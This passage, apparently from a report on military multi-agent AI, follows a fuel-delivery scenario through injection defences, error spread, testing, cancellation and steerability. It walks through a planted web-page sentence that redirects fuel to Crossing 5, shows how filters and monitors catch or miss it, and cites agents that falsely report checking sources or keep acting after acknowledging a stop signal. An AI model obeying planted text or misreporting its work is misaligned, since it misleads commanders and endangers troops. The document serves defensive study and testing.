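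Logging lets C find every other request that relied on the same web page and cancel those too, though it doesn't stop the message. The guidance advises keeping agents from writing to the logs, so that a compromised agent cannot erase its traces. A monitor can also watch the traffic as it happens. Paul and Nandy's monitor caught 84 per cent of the attacks that worked through the coordinating agent. It ran alongside the other software without delaying it, so its alarm might come after the trucks have left. B and C also need to combine their records, since neither can see the whole path from A, but the combined record would itself be a valuable target.

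The automatic checks take little time. In Paul and Nandy's system, signing and filtering 15 messages added 225 milliseconds, or 4.7 per cent, to a 4.8-second job. Confirming facts and waiting for people take far longer.

### One planted report from A to C

The planted sentence about Crossing 5 would pass some of these defences and meet others:

| Time | Without defences | Where a defence acts |
|---|---|---|
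| 2300: A's agent reads the web page | It copies the planted sentence into its report | A filter looks for instructions, and A's software records the page as the source |
| 0000: B's agent reads the report | It changes the delivery point to Crossing 5 | The identity check passes. The reader extracts only the fields, and B's software holds the change until a second source confirms it |
| 0030: B's agent asks C for fuel | C's agent accepts a genuine, signed request | The signed list of places contains only Crossing 3, so C's software refuses |
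| 0100: C loads the trucks | The trucks leave as soon as they are full | Loading goes ahead because C can undo it, but an officer must approve departure |
| 0300: The trucks are on the road | The fuel comes within range of enemy guns | The monitor raises an alarm, C recalls the trucks, and the logs show who else used the page |

If the sentence reads like an ordinary fact, the filter at A will probably miss it. The list of places is the most reliable barrier because it does not depend on a model detecting the attack. The list would not help if the planted report were false about whether Crossing 3 is safe, because Crossing 3 is already on it. Only an independent source or a well-informed officer could catch that.

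### The Five Eyes guidance and the cost of delay

The Five Eyes guidance sorts the dangers of AI agents into five groups. Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs. Design and configuration risks come from faulty set-up, such as checking permissions only at startup. Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues a goal in ways nobody intended or when attackers manipulate it. Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools, which let one failure spread. Accountability risks arise when long chains of decisions and scattered logs hide the cause of an action.

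NSA (2026) encourages defence organisations to adopt the guidance, which tells them to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to widen the agents' access gradually. Until security methods and standards mature, the guidance puts resilience, reversibility and containment before efficiency. For B and C, that means a way to deliver fuel if the agents fail, steps that people can undo, and limits on how far one bad message can spread. Read strictly, the guidance would keep agents out of the fuel request, because fuel for a force in combat is sensitive and not low-risk.

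The military replies that delay is also risky. Defense One's *Pentagon leaders love agentic AI. But it’s giving cyber criminals nation-state-like powers* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said staff were using agents to cut a two-week task to three hours. That task was mundane, but an enemy that plans faster can act first.

Dotterrer and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point make this case most fully. They describe a "control deficit", a growing gap between what agents can do and people's ability to secure, trust and govern them. The gap reinforces itself. People put little trust in insecure agents, so organisations delay using them and gain too little experience to write good rules. Opponents who face fewer restrictions adopt the same technology, which pressures defenders to field agents before fixing the original weaknesses. They cite a case from September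 2025, when Anthropic detected attackers using its Claude model to run a largely autonomous cyberattack.

Their argument rests on expert discussion and a review of published work, not on measurements of the harm caused by delay. It supports working on security and deployment at the same time, but not dropping the checks. They write that checking every action would cancel the benefit of automation, while checking too rarely would let errors build up. Speed also creates risk. Richard and colleagues point out that when agents delegate to one another, less time passes between a failure and its consequences.

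Whether a check delays the delivery depends on how much time is left before 0300, when C must start loading. A ten-minute call to confirm the crossing delays nothing if B's request arrives at 0030, but it makes the delivery late if the request arrives at 0255. In that case, C can start loading the trucks while the officer makes the call and hold them at the gate until the answer comes, because it can still unload them.

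## Stopping honest errors from spreading between agents

Fuel can also go to the wrong place without an attack. Suppose a drone films light trucks driving over the bridge at Crossing 3. A's agent reports that the bridge "appears able to carry trucks". B's agent shortens this to "bridge open to trucks", and C's agent sends loaded fuel tankers, which weigh several times as much as the trucks in the film. Every message has a valid signature and contains no hostile text, so the defences against attackers let them all through.

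In this case, a mistake gained credibility as agents relayed it. Errors can also arise when several plans, each valid on its own, contradict one another, or when agents built on the same model all make the same mistake.

### How a mistake gains credibility

A's agent had evidence only that light trucks had crossed. It inferred the rest, and B's agent dropped the word "appears", which had marked the inference. C's agent then received what looked like a fact that two commands agreed on. Richard and colleagues write that an error gains authority from each agent that relays it. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of ships at sea across changes of watch. It does not mark which parts are sightings and which are its own inferences, so the incoming officer cannot judge how far to trust the picture.

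*From Spark to Fire* (2026) measured this kind of spread by placing a small error in the first agent's instructions and counting the agents that adopted it. In chains, the count rose step by step as each agent passed its work to the next. An agent is more likely to adopt an error if it hears it from several others. In a hypothetical case where each of three agents has an independent 30 per cent chance of convincing a fourth, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. But if all three read the same report, the second and third add no evidence.

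Discussion between agents does not always help. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which agents criticised one another's views until a correct minority opinion disappeared. In another case, agents worked in sequence and produced a confident probability, although the later agents never checked whether the early evidence had any substance.

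The clearest military example reportedly involved one analyst using a chatbot rather than a network of agents. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. CNN revealed the incident on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

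Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* details CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public sources with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the material. The analyst used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, then circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely, learned how the analyst had produced it and stopped the operation.

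CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or which AI tool the analyst had used, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, so the story depends on unnamed sources. If they are right, much of the harm came from formatting that added no evidence but made a chatbot's guess look like the documents commanders normally trust. The sources also said that similar errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that intelligence experts told CNN the US government has no single standard for verifying its AI tools' output.

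### Valid plans that contradict one another

In another of Richard and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, a planning system divides its work among three subagents, one for sustainment (fuel, ammunition and other supplies), one for strikes, and one for collection by the sensors. Each returns a valid plan, but the plans may assume different timelines and different positions for the same forces.

In a hypothetical example, the strike agent plans an attack for 0500. The sustainment agent assumes the attack is at 0700 and delivers the fuel at 0600. The collection agent assumes it is at 0600 and sends a drone to locate the target at 0530. Each plan works for the hour it assumes, but at 0500 the force would attack without its fuel and before anyone had located the target.

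Testing each subagent separately would not reveal this error, because it arises only from combining the plans. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) likewise argues that accidents in automated systems can come from how parts interact, even when every part works as designed. Staff officers coordinating the three plans could have noticed the different hours while talking to one another. Richard and colleagues warn that this check disappears when an agent takes over the coordination. Their three subagents at least report to one planner, but A, B and C have no common planner, so perhaps nobody sees all three plans side by side.

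### Agents that share a model

Suppose a report gives a delivery date as 06/07, and B's agent reads this as 7 June when A meant 6 July. If C's agent runs on the same model, it will probably make the same mistake. B could ask C to read the date back, and the two would then agree on the wrong month.

Richard and colleagues warn that a fleet of agents built on one or two models can fail at once for the same reason, which tests of a single system cannot show. They cite research on vision and language systems that found separate decisions become more alike when they rely on the same underlying model. The Pentagon's platform offers models from several suppliers, but that gives no protection if B and C both choose the most popular one.

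### What the experiments measured

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) presents the best-known collection of such failures. It contains 1,642 traces, each a record of one run, from seven software frameworks for building teams of agents. The tasks were civilian ones in coding, mathematics and general assistance. According to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), a list of 14 failure modes came from analysing 150 traces with expert annotators. The annotators' agreement score was 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then labelled the full collection.

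The 14 failure modes fall into three groups. System design failures include poorly specified roles. Misalignment between agents includes ignoring another agent's input or going ahead without asking about something unclear. Verification failures include checking a result badly or not at all. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not fix all of these failures, because capable individuals can also fail in a badly organised group.

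*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) later applied the same list of failures to agents that carry out investigations. With the model Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones, while needless repetition was common in both, at 71 and 59 per cent. Improving verification is therefore a better use of effort than reducing repetition, although these figures do not prove that incorrect verification caused the failures, since a run that ends with a wrong answer has usually missed a chance to catch it. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that failed runs often finish without any error signal, so a task marked "completed" may still be wrong.

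A command can start looking for its agents' failures with a fairly small sample. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs by type, and random samples of 50 runs contained every broad category. Rare failures, such as misreading a tool's output, took far larger samples to find.

The most quoted figures come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and giving every arrangement the same computing budget. The six sets of tasks covered web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office work, software repair and computer administration.

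| Arrangement | How the agents worked | Error amplification | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Alone | 1.0 | 53.4% |
| Independent | Separately; the system joined their answers without comparing them | 17.2 | 63.0% |
| Decentralised | In debate with one another | 7.8 | 52.3% |
| Hybrid | Under a coordinator, with some direct contact | 5.1 | 54.8% |
| Centralised | Under a coordinator that checked their work | 4.4 | 53.7% |

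Kim and colleagues estimated the figure of 17.2 from the text that the agents produced, to measure the extra work caused by coordination failures. It applies to independent teams, whose agents never talk to one another, though some accounts apply it to decentralised teams, including *The Digital Battle Staff*, an essay by a retired US Army officer (Marshall, 2026). It cannot mean 17 times as many wrong results, because a single agent already fails more than half its tasks. Independent teams failed 1.18 times as many tasks as a single agent, and decentralised teams failed slightly fewer than a single agent.

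A simple bound in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) supports this reading. If each of n agents does a separate part of a job, errs independently with probability p, and any error spoils the result, the chance of failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np

Four such agents can therefore raise the chance of failure at most fourfold. Kim and colleagues also found that error amplification did not significantly predict success once they accounted for other features of the teams. B and C should not use 17.2 or 4.4 to estimate how many deliveries will go wrong.

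The type of task mattered more than one would guess from the multiples. A coordinator improved results in financial analysis by 81 per cent, because agents could study different sources at the same time. In Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. The steps of a fuel delivery also depend on one another, which is a reason to use few agents. But B and C cannot simply merge their agents, because each acts on a different commander's authority.

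All the agents in that study worked towards one goal. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the fuel case because its agents serve different principals, hold private files and can reach one another only by message. It covers more than 2,500 runs in 488 civilian scenarios, from legal work to contract negotiations, using recent models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

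In these runs, they found no agent that went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim, although some agents repeated calculations. One lead agent reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the four; another agent had quoted the text to it. Some agents noticed a contradiction but handled it badly. A shopping agent saw that a merchant's claim to be out of stock conflicted with the warehouse's list, then gave up on the purchase.

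Agents also tended to contact a colleague only when their instructions named what that colleague held. One reported that documents were "not provided" when other agents had them, but it had never asked those agents. Similarly, B's agent could report that no fuel was available without asking C. Software did much of the sorting of these runs, and the study shows which failures occur but not how often. Even so, B and C have good reason to build the checks into their systems rather than rely on the agents to start them.

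### The arithmetic of four handoffs

A handoff is the point where one agent's output becomes another's input. Suppose the fuel request has four: from A's agent to B's operations agent, on to B's supply sub-agent, then to C's logistics agent and finally to C's transport agent. All the figures here are invented. Each handoff is 97 per cent accurate, and a check catches and corrects a share c of the errors. The chance that the request arrives correct is

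(1 − 0.03 × (1 − c))⁴

| Check at each handoff | Errors caught | Requests correct after four handoffs | Wrong per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 88.5% | 115 |
| Independent | 80% | 97.6% | 24 |
| Shares the agents' blind spots | 20% | 90.7% | 93 |

The weak check takes about as much time as the good one but prevents only 22 of the 115 errors. Removing a handoff would prevent slightly more. If B's operations agent sent the request to C itself, only three handoffs would remain, and 91.3 per cent of requests would arrive correct without any check.

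The formula assumes that errors at different handoffs are unrelated, that no later agent repairs an earlier mistake and that checks never reject a correct message. Real errors may cluster, because an ambiguous report can confuse every agent that reads it. If they do, more requests would arrive correct than the formula predicts, but the incorrect ones would contain several errors.

### Measures for B and C

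The message about the bridge would have been safer with separate fields for what the drone saw and what A's agent concluded:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Observed | Light trucks crossed the bridge at 2100Z |
| Source | Command A drone film, with file number |
| Inferred | The bridge can probably carry loaded tankers |
| Inferred by | A's intelligence agent, with model and version |
| Confidence | Low; no engineer has inspected the bridge |

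Later agents may add inferences but may not alter the observation. Confidence should follow a rule like the one for permissions in a delegation chain. It can fall as a message travels, but it can rise only when someone adds evidence from a different origin. C's software could then refuse to route tankers over a bridge on a low-confidence inference and refer the decision to an engineer. The system has to record the source when it first stores a fact, because the source may be impossible to reconstruct later. Richard and colleagues note that operators seldom do this for agents' memories.

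B's software should also open the original source before it accepts any change to the place, time or quantity. This takes seconds if the file is on a shared network. If A cannot release the film to B, an officer at A has to confirm the observation, which takes longer.

Using different models helps most when one checks another's work. Kim and colleagues tried mixing strong and weak models in a web research task. Mixed teams under a coordinator scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams using only the strong model, and mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher. They did not measure whether mixed teams shared fewer mistakes, so the experiment is better evidence of the drawbacks of mixing models than of the benefits. B can limit the drawbacks by keeping its best model for the work and using another supplier's model for the check. But two suppliers may have trained their models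 on much of the same text, so a table of bridge weight limits is a more independent check than any second model.

For combined plans, each agent should list the assumptions its plan depends on, such as the hour of attack, the position of each unit and the route. Ordinary software can compare the lists and stop if one has 0500 as the hour of attack and another has 0700. Some agents in Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenarios similarly avoided conflicting records by confirming the terms line by line before filing them. An officer who knows the whole operation still has to read the combined plan, because the software cannot compare assumptions that no agent listed.

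Some errors will get through, so C should put off the steps that are hardest to undo. As before, it can load the trucks early, then check the bridge again before they leave. Richard and colleagues describe a proposed design that saves the state of a job at each stage and defines beforehand how to undo each action. Separate agents validate every handoff, but Richard and colleagues caution that this finds malformed messages and can miss well-formed ones that are wrong.

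A correction also has to reach every agent that used the mistake. If A withdraws its statement about the bridge at 0200, C's transport agent may still have both the old and new versions in memory and be unable to tell which is valid. A's correction should give the number of the message it replaces. Each command's software can then find the plans that relied on that message, suspend them and report back to A. An officer at A can telephone any command that has not replied.

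## Testing agents together before and after they are fielded

B and C could each test their own agent thoroughly and still find that the two fail when connected. Suppose B's agent writes "up to 40,000 litres", meaning the most that B's tanks will hold. B's testers pass the agent because they know what the phrase means. C's testers pass theirs because it delivers whatever quantity a request names. When the two agents are connected, C's agent treats the phrase as an order for 40,000 litres.

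In ordinary software, engineers agree on the interface between two programs in advance, and testers check each program against that specification. When agents communicate, part of the interface is text that one model writes during the operation and another interprets, so C's testers can't try out messages that B's agent has not written yet. Fixed fields reduce the problem, but a model still chooses what goes into them.

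### What existing tests assume

In their August 2026 study, Richard and colleagues asked how much confidence current testing methods can justify for agents in military command. They screened 26 documents, extracted 240 testing practices and interviewed about a dozen experts. They then worked out what each practice takes for granted about the system under test. The result was eight assumptions, all of which agents weaken:

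| Testers assume that | But with agents |
|---|---|
| The system's possible behaviour has known bounds | The agent makes up its steps as it works |
| They know what inputs it will receive | The agent chooses which sources to consult |
| They know what it connects to | Tools and sub-agents can join later |
| Repeated runs are independent samples of a stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory carries over |
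| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory changes behaviour without any declared change |
| The goal stays fixed | The agent can reorder its priorities |
| Tests of the parts predict the whole | Each agent works from another agent's output |
| A person can supervise it | Decisions can come too fast for a person to follow |

Testers need known bounds because they cannot test every case. They sort cases into classes and try one or two from each. In one of the study's hypothetical scenarios, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both are "unit reassignments", so a tester might try only the harmless one.

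The study separates a claim about a system, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects them. With agents, the weak part is the argument that the system will behave in the field as it did in the test. A programme can therefore complete every required test without showing that its agents are fit for use.

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record cannot support a broad claim about how a whole system will behave. It might support ten narrower claims, if the methods mature. Three of them concern what the system may do: that it is trustworthy in a limited role, that testers can recognise a bad plan even when the final answer looks fine, and that software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they happen. Another three concern stability: that testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation, that they can trace its cause, and that corrections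 arrive in time at everything that depends on the error.

The other four are about groups of agents: testers have confirmed that their findings about single agents hold for the group, and they can inspect the messages between agents, trace failures and the spread of errors, and detect abilities or goals that appear only in the group. The study makes no claims about supervision, which would require experiments with people.

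The study used only public documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, so classified programmes may already have filled some of the gaps. It included no experiments, and many of the methods it suggests are untested in military command. The experiments that support the procedure below are civilian.

### Defining the mission and its limits

Testing starts with a written statement of the mission and its limits. Developers of driverless cars list the roads, weather and speeds a car should handle. The statement for B and C might list diesel requests of up to 40,000 litres, three named crossings, and a radio link that may fail. The software should refuse anything outside those limits. Richard and colleagues caution that a battlefield is harder to describe in advance than a road, partly because an enemy is trying to change it.

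The statement must also say which agents may contact each other. Among 100,000 agents, the number of possible pairs is

100,000 × 99,999 / 2 ≈ 5 billion

Testing about 5 billion pairs of agents at one second per pair would take about 158 years. Testers can instead group agents into classes that share a model, tools and permissions. Twenty classes give 210 pairings, including each class paired with itself. If the rules permit only 30 of these pairings and software blocks the rest, testing each permitted pairing 300 times takes 9,000 runs. Agents in the same class can still have different memories and instructions, so testers should try several from each class.

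### Repeating identical runs

Next, testers repeat the same scenario with the same models, tools, instructions and starting memory to learn how much the results vary. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a set of 500 tasks. The score of a single configuration varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between identical runs. Scores varied even at the setting that should make a model always choose its most likely next word. Runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their text, and these small early differences led to different solutions.

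An average can hide this inconsistency. One of their agents solved 34.4 per cent of tasks on a single attempt and 52.9 per cent at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5 per cent all five times. The last figure matters most to a commander who needs fuel every night. *AgentLens* (2026) found that 16 of 32 test points gave mixed results over five identical runs, while each of the other 16 either always passed or always failed, so extra repeats are most useful on the mixed cases.

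Even a perfect record supports only a limited claim. If agents fail in 1 per cent of independent runs, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

Completing 300 test runs without a failure shows, at 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. An agent that fails in 0.5 per cent of runs would still pass all 300 about 22 per cent of the time. Showing a rate below 0.1 per cent at the same confidence takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

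Test runs are not independent if an agent remembers earlier ones. An agent that makes a lucky guess in its first run can succeed in the next 299 by reusing it. Testers can restore the same memory before each run, but then the results apply only to an agent with that memory. Testers should also start some runs from copies of memories that agents have built up over weeks of work.

Test runs are also not independent when agents share a model. Agents that all misread the date 06/07 may fail in every scenario with such a date and in no others. Suppose testers run ten scenarios 30 times each, and the result depends entirely on the scenario. The 300 runs then give only ten independent results, and ten results with no failures are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent. In that case, adding scenarios would help more than adding repeats.

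Weaker dependence also matters. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use a standard formula to convert n related results into an equivalent number of independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between them:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula has been applied to AI judges, but it also gives a rough guide for test runs. If the correlation between runs is just 0.01, 300 runs are equivalent to 75 independent ones, and testers can rule out only failure rates above about 4 per cent, rather than above 1 per cent.

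Different models can also make the same mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that 30 rough numerical estimates from different small models were about as useful as 1.65 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

### Varying the models and the arrangement

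Testers then change the parts of the system to see which ones matter. Suppose they have three models for B, three for C, three ways of arranging the agents and three states of the radio link. That makes 81 combinations, but a well-chosen set of nine includes every pair of settings at least once. Testing only these nine assumes that failures come from one or two settings at a time. Richard and colleagues note that nobody has confirmed this for agents.

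Comparisons between ways of coordinating agents can easily mislead. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 simulated customer-service tasks, using different methods of passing on lessons from earlier attempts. In the first round there were no lessons to pass on, so the methods should have scored about the same, but one beat another by 18 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the round, the same method scored 3 points lower than the other.

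Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then compared the noise they had measured with ten published gains from eight papers on coordination. Seven of the ten gains were below 12 points, the upper end of their main noise estimate. Richard and colleagues cite this as evidence that seven of ten recent designs have effects smaller than run-to-run noise, but Kaliyev and Maryanskyy are more cautious. Their noise estimate comes from one model on one set of tasks, and in a small trial on airline tasks the gaps almost vanished. They call the comparison "not a verdict" on the designs, any of which may work in its original setting.

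B and C should therefore measure the noise in their own tests before they credit an improvement to a new arrangement. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy calculate that reliably detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent success takes 249 tasks if both arrangements do the same ones, or 388 each if they do different ones. Detecting a 5-point rise takes 1,003 shared tasks or 1,565 different tasks each. Testers should also alternate the arrangements within one session, because *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) found that results can drift between sessions.

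### Inserting faults at handoffs

Testers can learn more about a handoff by damaging messages on purpose. The 14 failure modes that Cemri and colleagues catalogued give them a list of targets. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, inserted faults between agents in a study of more than 29,000 runs, on tasks such as online shopping and software repair. They recorded how often a failed run gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. B and C could insert the same kinds of fault:

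| Fault | Failures with no immediate sign | Version for B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the content missing | 76.2% | Remove the delivery point but keep the message valid |
| Content changed | 26.3% | Change 40,000 litres to 14,000 |
| Old message repeated | 10.0% | Resend last night's request |
| Message misses its deadline | 0% | Hold C's answer until after 0300 |
| Message lost at the last handoff | 0% | Delete C's answer |

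An incomplete message can look normal, whereas a missing one usually causes a visible problem. Testers should therefore score whether the agents or their software detected the fault, as well as whether the fuel arrived, because otherwise a delivery that arrived by luck would count as a success.

How the agents were arranged mattered more than which model they used. With faults present, agents in a chain succeeded in 3.3 per cent of runs and agents under a supervisor in 3.2 per cent. An arrangement that also sent the evidence directly to the final agent succeeded in 53.0 per cent. The researchers damaged only one of the two routes, so the result supports sending important facts by a second route but doesn't show that flat teams are better in general. For B and C, the second route could be a radio call between duty officers. Zhou and colleagues found that changing the model fixed at most 4.5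 per cent of failed runs.

A larger model did not help with broken tools either. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), faults cut the average score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger of the two models, six times the size of the smaller, lost at least as large a share of its score.

### Attacking the whole group

The attack team should target the agents as a connected group, because Jones and colleagues showed that safe models can produce unsafe results in combination. The team might, for example, repeat the Crossing 5 attack. Testers should count the attack as successful if the trucks would move, whichever agent was fooled. A failed attack shows only that one attempt did not work. Richard and colleagues also propose testing with contradictory goals, a corrupted agent and shortages of resources. They found no common published protocol for such tests, even at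 leading AI companies.

The test network needs to be separate from live systems. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures in their testing of models' cyber abilities.

### Testing cancellation

Like a correction, a cancellation has to reach every agent and stored plan it affects. Richard and colleagues warn that current designs often have difficulty doing this once information has spread to sub-agents and later sessions. Testers should cancel the request before C accepts it, during loading, after the trucks leave and while the link is down. They should measure the time until the last agent stops acting on the request, then check the next day whether an old summary has caused any agent to act on it again.

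A test's result can depend on its timing. Suppose C's transport agent checks for changes every 15 minutes, B cancels at 0250 and the trucks leave at 0300. If the checks are equally likely to fall at any point in the 15-minute cycle, the agent has a one-in-three chance of learning about the cancellation too late. A test that always cancels at midnight would not reveal this problem.

### Recording and replaying a run

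When a test fails, testers need to reproduce the failure. They can record each message, model output and tool response, then feed the recorded outputs back in the same order. A full replay repeats the old run, but it cannot test a repair to a part whose output comes from the recording.

In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) replay some parts of a run while other parts run live with new code. In the example of the weak bridge at Crossing 3, testers could replay the messages from A and B and run C's corrected software live. If C still sends tankers to the crossing, the repair has failed. They can repeat the test after every software change.

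Chawla and Koul tried this on six recorded incidents, including one in which a trading agent sold about $190,000 of shares in response to a request for about $1,000. In all six, their tests failed the faulty code and passed the repaired code. Tests that replayed every part failed both versions, because the new code never ran. The experiment used simulated models and very short jobs, and no agents exchanged messages, so it is only modest evidence for a case like B and C's.

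Live parts can also depart from the recording. If C's corrected agent asks about the bridge's weight limit and the old agent never did, the recording contains no answer. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends deciding in advance how to handle requests missing from the recording and resetting any data that a run may have changed. Models hosted by a supplier may not repeat their actions exactly, so *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports how often replayed actions match the originals. It found that a local model did repeat exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed. Recordings also contain any secrets the agents handled, so B and C must protect the recordings accordingly.

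### AI models as judges of test runs

At ten minutes each, reading the records of 9,000 test runs would take a person 1,500 hours. Testers therefore often have another AI model judge the records against written criteria for passing. This can work well when the criteria are explicit. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), an AI judge agreed with people on about 96 per cent of 941 decisions.

Broader judgements are harder for AI judges. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), they agreed with people on whether an action was safe in 78.6 per cent of cases. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found judges reliable on specific checks, such as which files an agent had read, but weaker at deciding from a long log whether the agent had followed its instructions throughout. A judge could therefore check whether B's agent stayed below 40,000 litres more easily than whether it followed the commander's intent all night.

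The wording of the criteria can also change the verdict. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) reworded safety policies without changing their meaning. Up to 9.1 per cent of verdicts changed, on top of those that changed when they simply reran the judge. A more capable judge showed no such increase, though some of its verdicts on clear cases still changed.

An agent's account of its work can also mislead a judge. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), researchers rewrote agents' stated reasoning but left their actions unchanged. When the new text described progress that had not happened, the share of failed runs that GPT-4o passed rose by 27 percentage points. Warning GPT-4o not to trust the reasoning reduced the increase to 18 points. The judges were mostly models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

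Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. Hossain and colleagues found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different suppliers were right about 92 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the formula above, they were worth only 1.4 independent judges.

Ordinary software should therefore check quantities, places and times, and the AI judge should look for problems in the text. People should read the runs the judge flags and a random sample of those it passes, to estimate how many failures it misses. If it misses one in five, 300 runs without a reported failure support a failure rate below about 1.25 per cent, rather than the 1 per cent they would support if it missed none. Richard and colleagues consider such judges better suited to exploring and sorting results than to certifying a system.

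### When a result stops being valid

A test result should come with conditions that cancel it. B and C might agree on these:

| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A new agent joins | All its permitted connections, and the whole group |
| A supplier changes a model | Normal variation, and every test that used the old model |
| A tool, permission or message format changes | Faults and cancellation at the affected handoffs |
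| Behaviour moves outside its normal range | The affected connection, after suspending it |
| Ninety days pass | A sample of scenarios, using the agents' current memories |

A new agent needs to be tested with the other agents as well as by itself, because its messages can change how they behave. Testers need not repeat every test after a small update. Richard and colleagues point to US rules for medical devices, under which a maker can get approval in advance for a defined range of changes.

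Testers can detect undeclared changes by keeping a frozen copy of the system they tested. They regularly give the copy and the working system the same requests and compare the results. The copy must stay frozen because a slow decline can go unnoticed if each comparison is only with the previous week's behaviour. Nobody has yet established how large a difference should trigger a new test.

### Fielding early or setting a threshold first

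Some evidence can be gathered only after agents are fielded, because a test cannot fully reproduce months of accumulated memory or a live enemy. This is the best argument for fielding early, and Dotterrer and colleagues add another by warning about the risks of delay. Richard and colleagues treat fielding as a decision that the responsible authority must keep reviewing, with an expiry date for the evidence and a named owner for each remaining uncertainty.

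But learning in service means that some failures affect real units. If agents fail on 1 per cent of requests and handle 20 a night, there is a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure within 15 nights. Such a failure may leave ambulances without fuel, whereas in a test it would waste some computer time. Staffs may also come to depend on the agents, which makes them harder to withdraw when problems appear.

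A threshold set beforehand avoids some of this harm, but can take a long time to meet. Showing that 30 permitted pairings each fail no more than 0.1 per cent of the time takes about 90,000 runs without a failure, and the agents may have changed before the tests finish. A single threshold for all uses would therefore delay harmless ones or let dangerous ones through too easily.

B and C could require a strict threshold for irreversible acts and let the agents start on other acts earlier. At first, the agents could process live requests while officers make the decisions. At 20 requests a night, this would give testers 300 cases in 15 nights without the agents moving any fuel. It would not show how the agents cope with the results of their own choices, such as a reserve that shrinks with each promise they make. In the next stage, the agents could reserve fuel and load trucks, with an officer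 still approving each departure.

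## Redirecting and stopping agents during an operation

Once agents reserve fuel and load trucks on live requests, commanders must be able to change the agents' orders while they work. Suppose B's commander learns at 0230 that the northern force is moving, and wants the fuel at Crossing 1 instead of Crossing 3. Steerability is the degree to which authorised people can direct, redirect and stop an agent and have the change take effect in time. A new order can fail at several points, so B and C should measure each one separately:

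| What has to happen | What to measure | A failure in the fuel case |
|---|---|---|
| The agent understands the new order | Correct answers about what has changed | It changes the place but also drops the deadline |
| It puts the new order before the old one | Share of later actions that serve the new order | It finishes the request for Crossing 3 first |
| It passes the order to every agent it has tasked | Share reached, and time until the last one | C's transport agent never receives the change |
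| Work under way stops or goes into reverse | Actions taken after the order, and how many people can undo | The trucks leave for Crossing 3 |
| Each agent confirms what it has done | Share of confirmations that match an outside check | The task reads "cancelled" while the trucks are on the road |

If each of the five parts works 95 per cent of the time and failures are independent, all five work together only 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵). An agent's acknowledgement of a stop signal is weak evidence that it will stop. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, classes a run as unsafe if the agent acknowledges the signal and then carries on.

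### Drifting away from a goal

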